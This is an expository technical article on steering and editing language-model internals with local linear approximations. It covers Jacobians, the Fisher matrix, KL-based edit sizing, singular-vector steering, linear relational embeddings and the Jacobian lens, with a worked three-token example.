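# Editing and steering language model internals with local linear approximations

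## Activations, edits and local approximations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. People who want different behaviour afterwards (fewer falsehoods, a corrected fact, another tone) often train the model further. With less computation, they can instead alter the activations, which are the numbers the network produces while it runs, or directly alter a chosen few of the weights. The first method is called activation steering and the second model editing. Both make a change partway through a large nonlinear computation, and that change has to pass through every later step before it affects the output. Close to its current state, however, the network behaves roughly like a linear map, sometimes with a quadratic correction,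 and people can calculate that map and use it to plan the edit.

### From tokens to probabilities

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because they can compute nearly everything about it exactly, uses vectors of 768 numbers. The vector for one token position at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is written h.

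Layers don't replace the activation; they add to it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write one layer of a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) as a pair of additions:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. The running total is called the residual stream. Adding a vector to it at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer.

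After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the activation into one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change any probability. The difference between two logits, z_A − z_B = log(p_A / p_B), is the log-odds of token A over token B, which makes it a convenient target for an edit.

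### Two kinds of edit

An activation edit replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the edit. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average on examples that show its opposite. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several organisational values at once, adds the vector each time the model generates a token. The weights don't change, so the original model is restored when the vector is no longer added.

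A weight edit replaces a matrix W with W + Δ. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the linear step inside a layer as s = Wa + b, where a is the incoming vector and b is a constant vector. The edit changes s by Δa, so it also adds a vector to an activation, but that vector depends on the input. In the simplest case, Δ = ukᵀ, a column vector times a row vector, and the edit adds u multiplied by the dot product of k and a. This product is large when a points along k and zero when a is at right angles to k. Adding the same αv at every position, by contrast, is equivalent to changing b. Weight edits apply to every text the model later processes, which makes their side effects harder to foresee.

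### A model with three tokens

A model small enough to work through by hand can illustrate most of the ideas. It has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (x, y), which starts at (0, 0).

| Token | Logit | Gradient with respect to (x, y) | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | (1, 1) | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | (0, 0) | 1/3 |
| C | 2x | (2, 0) | 1/3 |

The gradient of a quantity is the vector of its first derivatives, so the entry for C means that C's logit rises by 2 for each unit increase in x and does not change with y.

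Suppose we want to make A more likely relative to B without changing the probability of C. The target is the log-odds of A over B, which equals x + y and has gradient q = (1, 1). Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) discuss a prompt with the same structure in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. After "He is my", an edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". In their illustration, adding the concept's own direction to the activation moves it into a region where "friend" becomes more likely.

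### Taylor expansions and what they leave out

Let f be any quantity that depends on the activation, and let δ be a small edit. A Taylor expansion predicts f after the edit from derivatives taken before it:

f(h + δ) = f(h) + Jδ + ½ δᵀKδ + remainder

J holds the first derivatives of f, and K holds the second. When f has many components, such as all the logits, J is the Jacobian matrix, with one row per component, and each component has its own Hessian K. Stopping after Jδ gives the first-order, or linear, approximation, and keeping the quadratic term gives the second-order one. The remainder is the approximation's error. For a smooth function, it shrinks with the square of the step size in the first-order approximation and with the cube in the second-order one.

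In the three-token model, moving y from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.3333 to 0.3559. The first derivative of this probability with respect to y is p_A(1 − p_A) = 2/9 at y = 0, so the linear prediction is 0.3333 + 0.0222 = 0.3556. The second derivative is 2/27, which adds 0.0004 and brings the prediction to 0.3559, differing from the true value only in the fifth decimal place. The agreement gets worse for larger steps, and how quickly it does so must be measured.

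The three-token model is simpler than a real network because its logits are exactly linear in x and y, so J is the same everywhere and only the softmax is nonlinear. In a transformer, attention, the MLPs and the normalisation are nonlinear too. Skifstad and colleagues handle this by linearising each layer separately. If A_k is the Jacobian of layer k, a small deviation δ_k entering that layer leaves it as roughly A_kδ_k. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers above the edit, and then the Jacobian of the output step, gives the J that maps a small edit to the approximate change in the logits.

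With 4,096 activation coordinates and a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, that matrix has about 400 million entries for one position in one text. Practical methods therefore compute only its product with particular vectors, without forming the full matrix.

### Why α means different things in different places

Scaling a vector of length 1 by α = 8 gives an edit of length 8. This is 40 percent of the length of a typical activation if that length is 20, but 5 percent if it is 160.

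Differences of that size occur within a single model. Heimersheim and Turner reported in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) that the length, or norm, of the residual stream in GPT2-XL grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. The explanation they favoured was that normalisation makes it easier for a layer to outweigh what is already in the stream, by writing something slightly larger, than to cancel it. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in all the models it tested, though the pattern varies even within one model family. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to this growth the different effects that identical coefficients have at different layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that norms also rise with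 model size, but that papers conventionally report α in raw units anyway.

An edit's effect depends on its length relative to that of h, not on its absolute length, because each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, the next block's computation then depends on the direction of h far more than on its length. If v is at right angles to h, adding αv turns the activation through an angle whose tangent is the length of αv divided by the length of h. In the example above, the same α and v turn the activation by about 22 degrees in one place and 3 in the other.

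The length of v is a further source of confusion, since raw difference-of-means vectors come out longer for some behaviours and layers than for others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, deals with both by reporting a relative strength,

η = ‖αv‖ / r

where the double bars mean length and r is the average length of unedited activations at that layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead scale the edit to the norm of each token's own activation.

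Whether one average norm per layer is good enough seems to depend on the model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much norms vary within a layer by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Past the first three layers, this ratio never exceeded 0.085 in its four main models, and across all eight models it reached 0.146. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found fairly uniform norms in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much larger variation in Gemma. Both papers measured only the last token of each text, so norms could well vary more at other positions.

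Relative strength η puts edit sizes on a common scale, but two edits with the same η can still have different effects, because the network may be very sensitive to one direction and almost insensitive to another. Comparing their effects requires measuring the change at the output.

### Measuring an edit by what it does to the output

The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distribution p before the edit and p′ after it:

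KL(p‖p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric in general, but Martens notes that the two orderings agree to second order, so the choice of ordering hardly matters for small edits.

For softmax outputs the KL divergence has a convenient exact form, which Park and colleagues take as their starting point. Write Z(z) for the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all tokens, and Δz for the change in the logits. Then

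KL(p‖p′) = log Z(z + Δz) − log Z(z) − Σᵢ pᵢΔzᵢ

Now expand log Z to second order. Its first derivatives are the probabilities pᵢ, so the linear part of the expansion cancels against the last sum. Only the quadratic part survives:

KL ≈ ½ ΔzᵀHΔz, with H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

H is the softmax Fisher matrix. Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last step is to replace Δz by its own linear approximation, Jδ:

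KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the Fisher matrix at the edited layer. The formula has no linear term because the KL divergence is at its minimum when there is no edit, so doubling a small edit roughly quadruples the divergence. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for an edit at any intermediate layer, with an error that shrinks like the cube of the edit's length. Its J stops just before the unembedding and its H includes the unembedding matrix, but the product G is the same.

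The formula is easier to interpret as a variance. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which edits the activation right before the unembedding, points out that the approximate KL divergence is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, with each token weighted by its current probability. An edit that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its variance is correctly zero. Likely tokens have a large weight, while a token with a probability of one in a million adds very little unless its logit changes enormously.

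The same reading gives G for the three-token model as the covariance matrix of the logit gradients. The gradients are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 0), each with weight 1/3, and their mean is (1, 1/3). Subtracting the mean leaves

- (0, 2/3) for A
- (−1, −1/3) for B
- (1, −1/3) for C

The variance in x is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The variance in y is (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9. The covariance is (0 + 1/3 − 1/3)/3 = 0. Hence

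G = diag(2/3, 2/9)

Edits of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same length, and both raise the log-odds of A over B by 0.1. According to G, the edit along x causes a KL divergence of 0.00333 and the edit along y only 0.00111, a third as much. The exact values are 0.00333 and 0.00112. (The quadratic formula is slightly too high along x and slightly too low along y, which fits a warning from Entesari and colleagues that neither quantity is an upper bound on the other in general.) The edit along x causes more divergence because it also raises the probability of C, from 0.333 to 0.367. The edit along y lowers it to 0.322, because the probability of A rises partly at C's expense.

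A factor of three is small compared with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, where they could compute G exactly. The largest eigenvalue of G was typically around 50 to 95 million times the smallest, depending on the layer. If an edit is small enough for the formula to hold, making it in the most sensitive direction disturbs the output tens of millions of times as much as making an edit of the same length in the least sensitive one. Treating all directions alike therefore describes such a model poorly.

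### The same matrix under another name

G also appears in optimisation theory, as the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose L is a loss that depends on the logits. Its exact Hessian with respect to the activation is

JᵀH_L J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) × (Hessian of zⱼ)

where H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The product JᵀH_L J carries the curvature of the loss and treats the network as linear, while the sum carries the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the product and drops the sum. If L is the negative log-probability of a token under a softmax, H_L is exactly H, and Martens shows that the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices then coincide.

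For an ordinary training loss, G only approximates the Hessian because it omits the network's curvature. For the KL divergence at the unedited state, the derivatives ∂L/∂zⱼ are all zero, so the omitted curvature term vanishes and G is the exact Hessian. As the edit grows, the network's curvature starts to contribute to the Hessian.

Weight edits also have a Fisher matrix. Here J contains derivatives with respect to the weights, and the matrix is the average of JᵀHJ over many texts, since the new weights will apply to all of them. Many practical methods substitute the "empirical Fisher", which uses the gradient for the token that came next in the data, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher takes less computation, but *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns that it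 is not guaranteed to capture useful curvature.

The discussion so far covers the prediction of a single next token. Over a longer response, the total KL divergence is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over the texts that the edited model writes. Changing an early word can lead the model to write sentences it would not otherwise have written. Entesari and colleagues show that, for a response of fixed length, G matches the gradient of this total only to first order in the size of the edit.

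### What the approximation has to answer

An edit requires a choice of direction. In the three-token model, the target rises fastest along q, the (1, 1) direction, but a step that way raises C's logit as much as A's. The direction (1, 3) disturbs the distribution least for the same gain in the log-odds of A over B.

J and G give a prediction for an edit of any size, including sizes at which the prediction is useless, so choosing the size of an edit also requires determining the range over which the approximation is accurate.

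We still need to know what else an edit will change. With three tokens, we can just look at C. In a real model, G covers only the next-token distribution for the texts used to compute it, and an edit that appears to change little there may still do damage on a different prompt or 200 tokens later.

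## Measuring sensitivity and finding directions to edit

We can usually choose an edit without computing the full Jacobian J. Multiplying J by a single vector is enough to estimate how the outputs would respond to a proposed edit, or to find the edit that would raise a chosen score fastest. Standard software computes such products in a few passes through the model.

### Derivatives without the full Jacobian

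The Jacobian-vector product Jv gives the rate at which each output changes as the activation moves along an edit direction v. Forward-mode differentiation computes it in one run of the model, carrying a second vector with each activation to record how fast that activation is changing. The vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu is the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the sum of the outputs weighted by u. Backpropagation computes it in one forward and one backward pass, however many coordinates the activation has.

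In the three-token model, the weights u = (1, −1, 0) give the log-odds of A over B, and Jᵀu = (1, 1) is the gradient q from before. The edit direction v = (0, 1) gives Jv = (1, 0, 0), so A's logit rises and the other two do not change.

Without forward-mode software, we can estimate Jv by running the model on two slightly shifted activations:

Jv ≈ [f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)] / 2ε

This central finite difference takes two forward passes. For the probability of A along y, ε = 0.1 gives 0.2221, against an exact derivative of 0.2222. Comparing one shifted state with the unshifted one takes only one new pass if the unshifted output is already available, but it gives 0.2258. Reducing ε helps only up to a point, because the method subtracts two nearly equal numbers and rounding errors eventually outweigh the improvement. This happens at a larger ε in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models often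 use.

Backward passes alone can also produce Jv. Jᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating the dot product of v and Jᵀu with respect to u gives Jv exactly. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) uses this double-backward construction to avoid computing any Jacobian explicitly.

| What we want | How to get it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
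| Jv | forward mode | one forward pass carrying a second vector |
| Jv | central finite difference | two forward passes |
| Jv | double backward | one forward and two backward passes |
| Jᵀu | backpropagation | one forward and one backward pass |
| all of J | one row at a time | one forward pass, then one backward pass per output coordinate |
| top k singular vectors | power iteration | k products of each kind per round |
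| rank-k approximation | randomized decomposition | slightly more than k products of each kind |

Some methods need the whole matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) computes it between an intermediate layer and the end of the model, using one backward pass per output coordinate for each of 1,000 prompts. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, that would be about four million backward passes before any batching. But each pass gives derivatives for every layer and token position at once, and the result can be reused.

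Often we want only the directions to which the network is most sensitive, and we can find them with the singular value decomposition of J. The decomposition splits J into separate channels. Each channel maps one input direction, a right singular vector, to one output direction and scales it by a singular value. The top right singular vector is therefore the edit of length 1 that produces the largest linear response.

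Power iteration finds the top right singular vector of J without building the full matrix. We start from a random v, compute Jv, then Jᵀ(Jv), rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. In the three-token model, starting from (1, 1), the ratio of y to x goes from 1 to 0.333, 0.250 and 0.238, approaching the exact value of 0.236. Each round multiplies the unwanted component, relative to the wanted one, by the squared ratio of the second singular value to the first, which is 0.146 here. If the two singular values are almost equal, convergence is slow and the individual vectors aren't well determined. Block power iteration finds several vectors at once by updating them together and making them perpendicular again after each round.

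Randomized decomposition multiplies J by a few more than k random vectors, builds an orthonormal basis Q from the results, and computes QᵀJ with vector-Jacobian products. QᵀJ has only a few rows, so its ordinary singular value decomposition is quick to compute. One or two rounds of power iteration improve the approximation when the singular values fall off slowly.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) steers image generators. For a model of small face images, the method decomposes the full 1,024 × 1,024 Jacobian at every steering step. This exact calculation is impractical for Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the method uses power iteration instead, computing Jv with finite differences and Jᵀu with backpropagation. The first steering step takes five rounds, and later steps take two because each starts from the direction found at the previous step. The same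 saving might be possible in a language model if its most sensitive direction changes slowly from token to token.

### The detached Jacobian predicts the output, not the response

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes a matrix that is easy to confuse with J. Many nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply or divide a vector by a value that depends on the input, such as an attention weight, the divisor in normalisation or a gate in the MLP. Golden fixes these values at what they are for a given text and differentiates the remaining computation, which is linear. Multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the text's input embeddings reproduces the model's output embedding, apart from rounding, with no constant term.

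For f(x) = x² at x = 3, holding one of the two factors at 3 turns the function into 3x. The slope of 3x, called the detached slope, is 3, and multiplying it by x gives the correct output, 9. The ordinary derivative is 6. If x increases to 3.1, the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, while the detached slope predicts 3 × 3.1 = 9.3. The detached slope misses about half the change because it ignores the growth of the factor we held fixed.

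The detached Jacobian must therefore be recomputed for each input, and being exact at one input is no evidence about the effect of an edit. Golden still uses it for steering, as a heuristic. He takes the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the scaled embeddings of a new phrase such as "Here is a painting of the", and adds the result to the layer's activation. The model then continues the new phrase with text about the Golden Gate Bridge, even where that hardly fits. These examples show what the operator can do, but not how often it works. From here on, "Jacobian" means the ordinary Jacobian.

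### One prompt or an average over many

J depends on the text as well as the layer. For an edit that only has to work on one prompt, the obvious choice is J at that prompt. A steering vector for general use has to work on new prompts, so most methods average J over a sample of prompts.

A simple argument supports averaging the Jacobian over contexts. If u marks the output we want to raise, an edit δ raises it in context i by about uᵀJᵢδ. The mean gain over all contexts is about uᵀJ̄δ, where J̄ is the mean Jacobian, so among edits of a given length, the one along J̄ᵀu raises the output most on average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, because expectation is linear, the averaged vector in Gurnee and colleagues' method is still exactly the steepest first-order direction across contexts.

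But the best edit on average can be bad in a particular context. Suppose the gradient of the target is (4, 0) in one context and (−1, 1) in another. Their mean is (1.5, 0.5). To first order, adding this mean raises the target by 6 in the first context and lowers it by 1 in the second. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) gives this as one reason fixed steering vectors have weak or reversed effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites measurements by Tan and colleagues in which a vector from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference-of-means recipe described earlier, pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 percent of inputs.

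Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians for a different reason. They want directions that dispose a model to say a word in general, and a single prompt's Jacobian mixes that disposition with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. They varied the sample from 1 to 1,000 prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and found that 10 prompts were enough to beat two older methods for reading activations. More prompts brought modest improvements. Some Jacobians were large enough to distort a mean, but using medians or removing outliers didn't make much difference.

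### The gradient of a concept score

If we can write the target as a differentiable score, its gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest for a given length of edit. The score can be computed from the model's output, like the log-odds of one answer over another, in which case the gradient requires one backward pass through the layers above the edit. The score can also come from a small classifier that estimates from the activation itself whether the text shows some property. This gradient is faster to compute because it doesn't require a pass through the rest of the model, but it doesn't account for the later layers.

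A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it yields one fixed steering vector. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* trains a nonlinear score instead and recomputes the gradient at each activation, so the steering direction can vary with context. The method learns the score in a space shared by several layers in order to coordinate edits across them. The paper reports stronger and more reliable control than with fixed vectors across several models and tasks.

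A classifier can be accurate on natural activations and still have an unhelpful gradient, because it is trained to separate examples, not to predict what an edit will do. The gradient also doesn't account for side effects, which a later section covers.

### Linear relational embeddings

Following a gradient raises a score, but the gradient doesn't specify how the rest of the output should change. If we know the whole output change we want, we can instead invert the linear approximation to find the edit that would produce it. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to change which facts a model outputs.

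They studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name at some middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. If the model's computation between the two is nearly linear for a given relation, then

o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is the mean Jacobian of o with respect to s over eight example subjects, and b is the mean of o − Ws over the same examples. Hernandez and colleagues call this a linear relational embedding (LRE). With β = 1, the LRE would be an averaged first-order Taylor approximation. They found that W underestimated the size of changes in the output, which they attributed to normalisation, so they scaled it up by β (2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021). In Rohweder and colleagues' description, the formula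 adds a subject-dependent term to an average output that is the same for every subject. Unless β enlarges the subject-dependent term, the average dominates and every subject gets much the same answer.

Hernandez and colleagues first checked whether the LRE gave the same answer as the full model, a property they call faithfulness. They tested 47 relations, using only facts the model got right. For 48 percent of the relations, the LRE agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. It agreed more often than a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples, and more often than a method that only added a constant vector. The LRE failed on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for more than 6 percent of them.

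The edit comes from inverting W. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, they took o′, the output activation for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, and computed

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudoinverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix may not have one. In the three-token model, suppose we want to raise A's logit by 0.1 and leave the other two unchanged. Solving for the edit gives (0, 0.1), whereas a step along the gradient q would also raise C's logit.

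Inverting W amplifies errors when some of its singular values are small. If W multiplies one direction by 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the corresponding part of o′ − o adds a component of length 10 to the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the largest singular values, and chose how many by grid search for each relation.

They counted an edit as a success if the first token of the new answer became the model's top prediction. On selected relations, the edits did about as well as replacing s outright with the other subject's activation, which is the most one could expect. Edit success was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. To give the right answer for a new subject, the formula has to get the whole output roughly right, while an edit only has to push the model far enough towards an answer it can already produce, and the real network then computes the output. The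 two scores also correlated strongly (R = 0.84), but only when they chose the layer and rank that gave the best edits.

Later work complicates the interpretation of faithfulness. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found on GPT-J and Llama-7B that multiplying by the mean Jacobian, without b, models relations between word forms nearly as well as the full formula. Rohweder and colleagues reran the method on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, and found faithfulness of 87.5 percent for countries' capitals but 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They then measured what the model predicted about each subject after the neutral words "is known for". That measure used no information about the relation, but it predicted LRE faithfulness across 28 relations with a rank correlation of 0.74. So whether a fact can be read linearly seems to depend largely on how prominent it already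 is in the subject's activation.

Some of the high scores are also easier to get than they seem. For the relation between people and their universities, OLMo's predicted first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a formula that always produced that token would score well. High scores are similarly easier to get on relations with few possible answers.

### Power Steering

Unlike these methods, which all start from a known target, Power Steering first finds directions the network is sensitive to, and people find out afterwards what those directions do. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) take the Jacobian of the activations at a later target layer with respect to those at an earlier source layer, and use its top right singular vectors as steering vectors. Block power iteration finds several of them in roughly 15 forward passes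 per pair of layers. Computing the full Jacobian would take thousands of backward passes per pair for Qwen3-14B, the open model they tested, because its activations have 5,120 coordinates.

Their method is the linear version of MELBO, an older method that uses nonlinear optimisation to search for the fixed-length edit at the source layer that changes the target layer most. If we replace the layers in between with their Jacobian, the solution is the Jacobian's top right singular vector, which power iteration finds with much less computation.

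Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering and MELBO with CAA on seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. They measured steering both by the difference in logits between possible first tokens of the answer and by having a language model judge sampled responses. Both methods steered the targeted behaviours more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the logit measure, but MELBO had a modest advantage on sampled responses.

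The linear shortcut lost little on this model. But one would expect a local approximation to do best on a first-token logit, because small differences can accumulate over many tokens in a sampled response. The comparison also covers only one model and one family of evaluations, and it tests transfer only between related questions.

The calculation doesn't link a singular vector to a particular behaviour. In the three-token model, the top right singular vector is about (0.97, 0.23). Adding one unit of it raises C's logit by 1.95 and A's by 1.20, so it is a poor way to favour A without affecting C. The decomposition also doesn't determine the sign, because if v is a singular vector, so is −v. Researchers therefore have to test each candidate in both directions to see what it does.

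*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures how strongly behaviour responds to perturbations of a steering vector in different directions, and finds that the most sensitive directions are catastrophic for steering. It attributes this to the later layers' Jacobian, which determines how these directions affect the logits and varies erratically from input to input. Projecting the CAA vector onto the least sensitive directions revealed that the vector had the wrong sign on three of the four tasks.

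These findings can both be true. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* analyses the curvature of a behaviour's response, while Ayyub and Strand decompose the Jacobian between two layers. A direction can be very sensitive and still have consistent effects. But a large singular value alone doesn't show that the effects are consistent, and the only way to find out is to test the vector on prompts that weren't used to compute it.

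### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives every direction a name from the start. Gurnee and colleagues define, for layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This is the response of the final residual stream at position t′ to a small change at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over prompts, over positions t, and over all t′ from t onwards, so it covers a model's later words as well as its next one. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix then gives one row per token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, token w has the vector

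v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding, with the fixed scaling from the last normalisation step folded in. This is the averaged gradient of w's logit, up to the normalisation. The dot product of v_w with an activation scores how strongly that activation disposes the model to say w, and adding v_w to the activation strengthens the disposition.

The lens resembles an LRE, but Rohweder and colleagues note that it averages over many kinds of prompt, covers many output positions, and drops the constant term b. It also generalises the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. The logit lens works tolerably in late layers but worse in early ones, where the model represents the same concepts along different directions.

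To test whether a model computes with these vectors, the authors swapped them. Given a source word and a target word, they put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and computed

c = V†h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The two numbers in c are the amounts of each vector in the activation, and the edit swaps them. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The activation determines the size of the edit, so the method needs no α, although the authors sometimes double the edit.

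In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it at the middle layers. Swapping its representation for that of "ant" at every token position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

In a test on 50 such two-step factual prompts, the replacement was chosen at random from the same category. The swap made the matching new answer rank first in 70 percent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

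The "ant" vector might partly encode "6", in which case the swap would simply insert the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' own vectors at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is consistent with the model working out the animal first and then the number of legs.

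Other tests on Sonnet 4.5 had mixed success. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping the item's vector for another item's put the new item among the top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. Counting the top five is a looser criterion than counting only the top answer, and the task is easier because the swapped word is itself the answer.

A harder test applied one swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the correct new answer the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53 percent). Failures clustered where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the edit. Swaps worked most reliably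 for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model calculates with a representation of numbers other than their lens vectors.

Even a successful swap doesn't replace a concept everywhere. When a swap from "Spanish" to "French" was applied to the question following a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. This may suit someone who wants a narrow edit, but getting the model to write in French requires a different vector.

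The lens has vectors only for single-token words, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. One variant of the lens holds the attention patterns fixed while differentiating, which is a partial version of Golden's detachment. It sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect than the full derivative did, so the most accurate derivative for a tiny change doesn't always give the most effective direction for a large one.

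### First-Order Steering

People who can train a model to show a behaviour can also differentiate that training. The usual tool is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small matrix ΔW that training produces and that one adds to the model's weights. With several behaviours, each adapter gets its own strength:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

This way of combining adapters has the name task arithmetic. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, treat the hidden state at layer ℓ as a function of the strengths s and expand it around s = 0:

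h(s) = h(0) + s₁ ∂h/∂s₁ + s₂ ∂h/∂s₂ + … + r(s)

Each derivative ∂h/∂s_k is a vector in activation space that describes how the activations change when a small amount of adapter k is applied. This vector depends on the prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average the matrix of derivatives over a sample of prompts. Each column of the average is the steering vector for one behaviour, and adding columns combines behaviours. The matrix has one column per adapter, so three behaviours need three Jacobian-vector products per prompt, far fewer than the thousands of backward passes needed for a full Jacobian between layers. Training the adapters takes most of the compute.

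Taylor's theorem bounds the remainder:

‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ × (Σᵢ max ‖Hᵢ‖) × ‖s‖²

Hᵢ is the Hessian of the i-th coordinate of the hidden state with respect to s, and ‖Hᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum is taken over all strengths between 0 and s. ‖s‖² is 1 when one behaviour is at full strength and 3 when three are, so the same curvature allows three times the error with three behaviours.

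Averaging the derivatives over prompts adds a second error. Let Q be the largest rate at which the derivatives change with the input activation, and L the greatest distance between two activations in the sample. Then the mean squared distance between each prompt's derivatives and the sample average is at most L²Q²/2. Both bounds are worst cases and concern the hidden state. They show which quantities to keep small, but a small error in the hidden state can still matter if later layers are very sensitive to it.

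To reduce these quantities, the authors designed a merging procedure, HeRD-Merging (Hessian-regularised differentiable merging). It adds correction matrices that act only when behaviours are combined. For two behaviours,

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + η s₁s₂R

Training first fits R by gradient descent so that the merged model's next-token probabilities match a blend of those from the separately adapted models. A least-squares procedure then sets η, balancing four aims: preserving that match, reducing the curvature in s relative to the first derivative, reducing the variation of the derivatives across prompts, and keeping the corrections small. The curvature and variation terms are sampled ratios, used in place of the full Hessian norms, which would take too long to compute.

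The derivative of the correction s₁s₂R is zero at s = 0, so a first-order expansion in s drops the correction and gives the task-arithmetic vectors. Kunda and colleagues therefore linearise with respect to the weights and keep the product of strengths. The edit becomes s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₁s₂a₁₂, where a₁₂ is an extra steering vector for the combination. When only one behaviour is active, the extra term is zero and the edit is the same as under task arithmetic.

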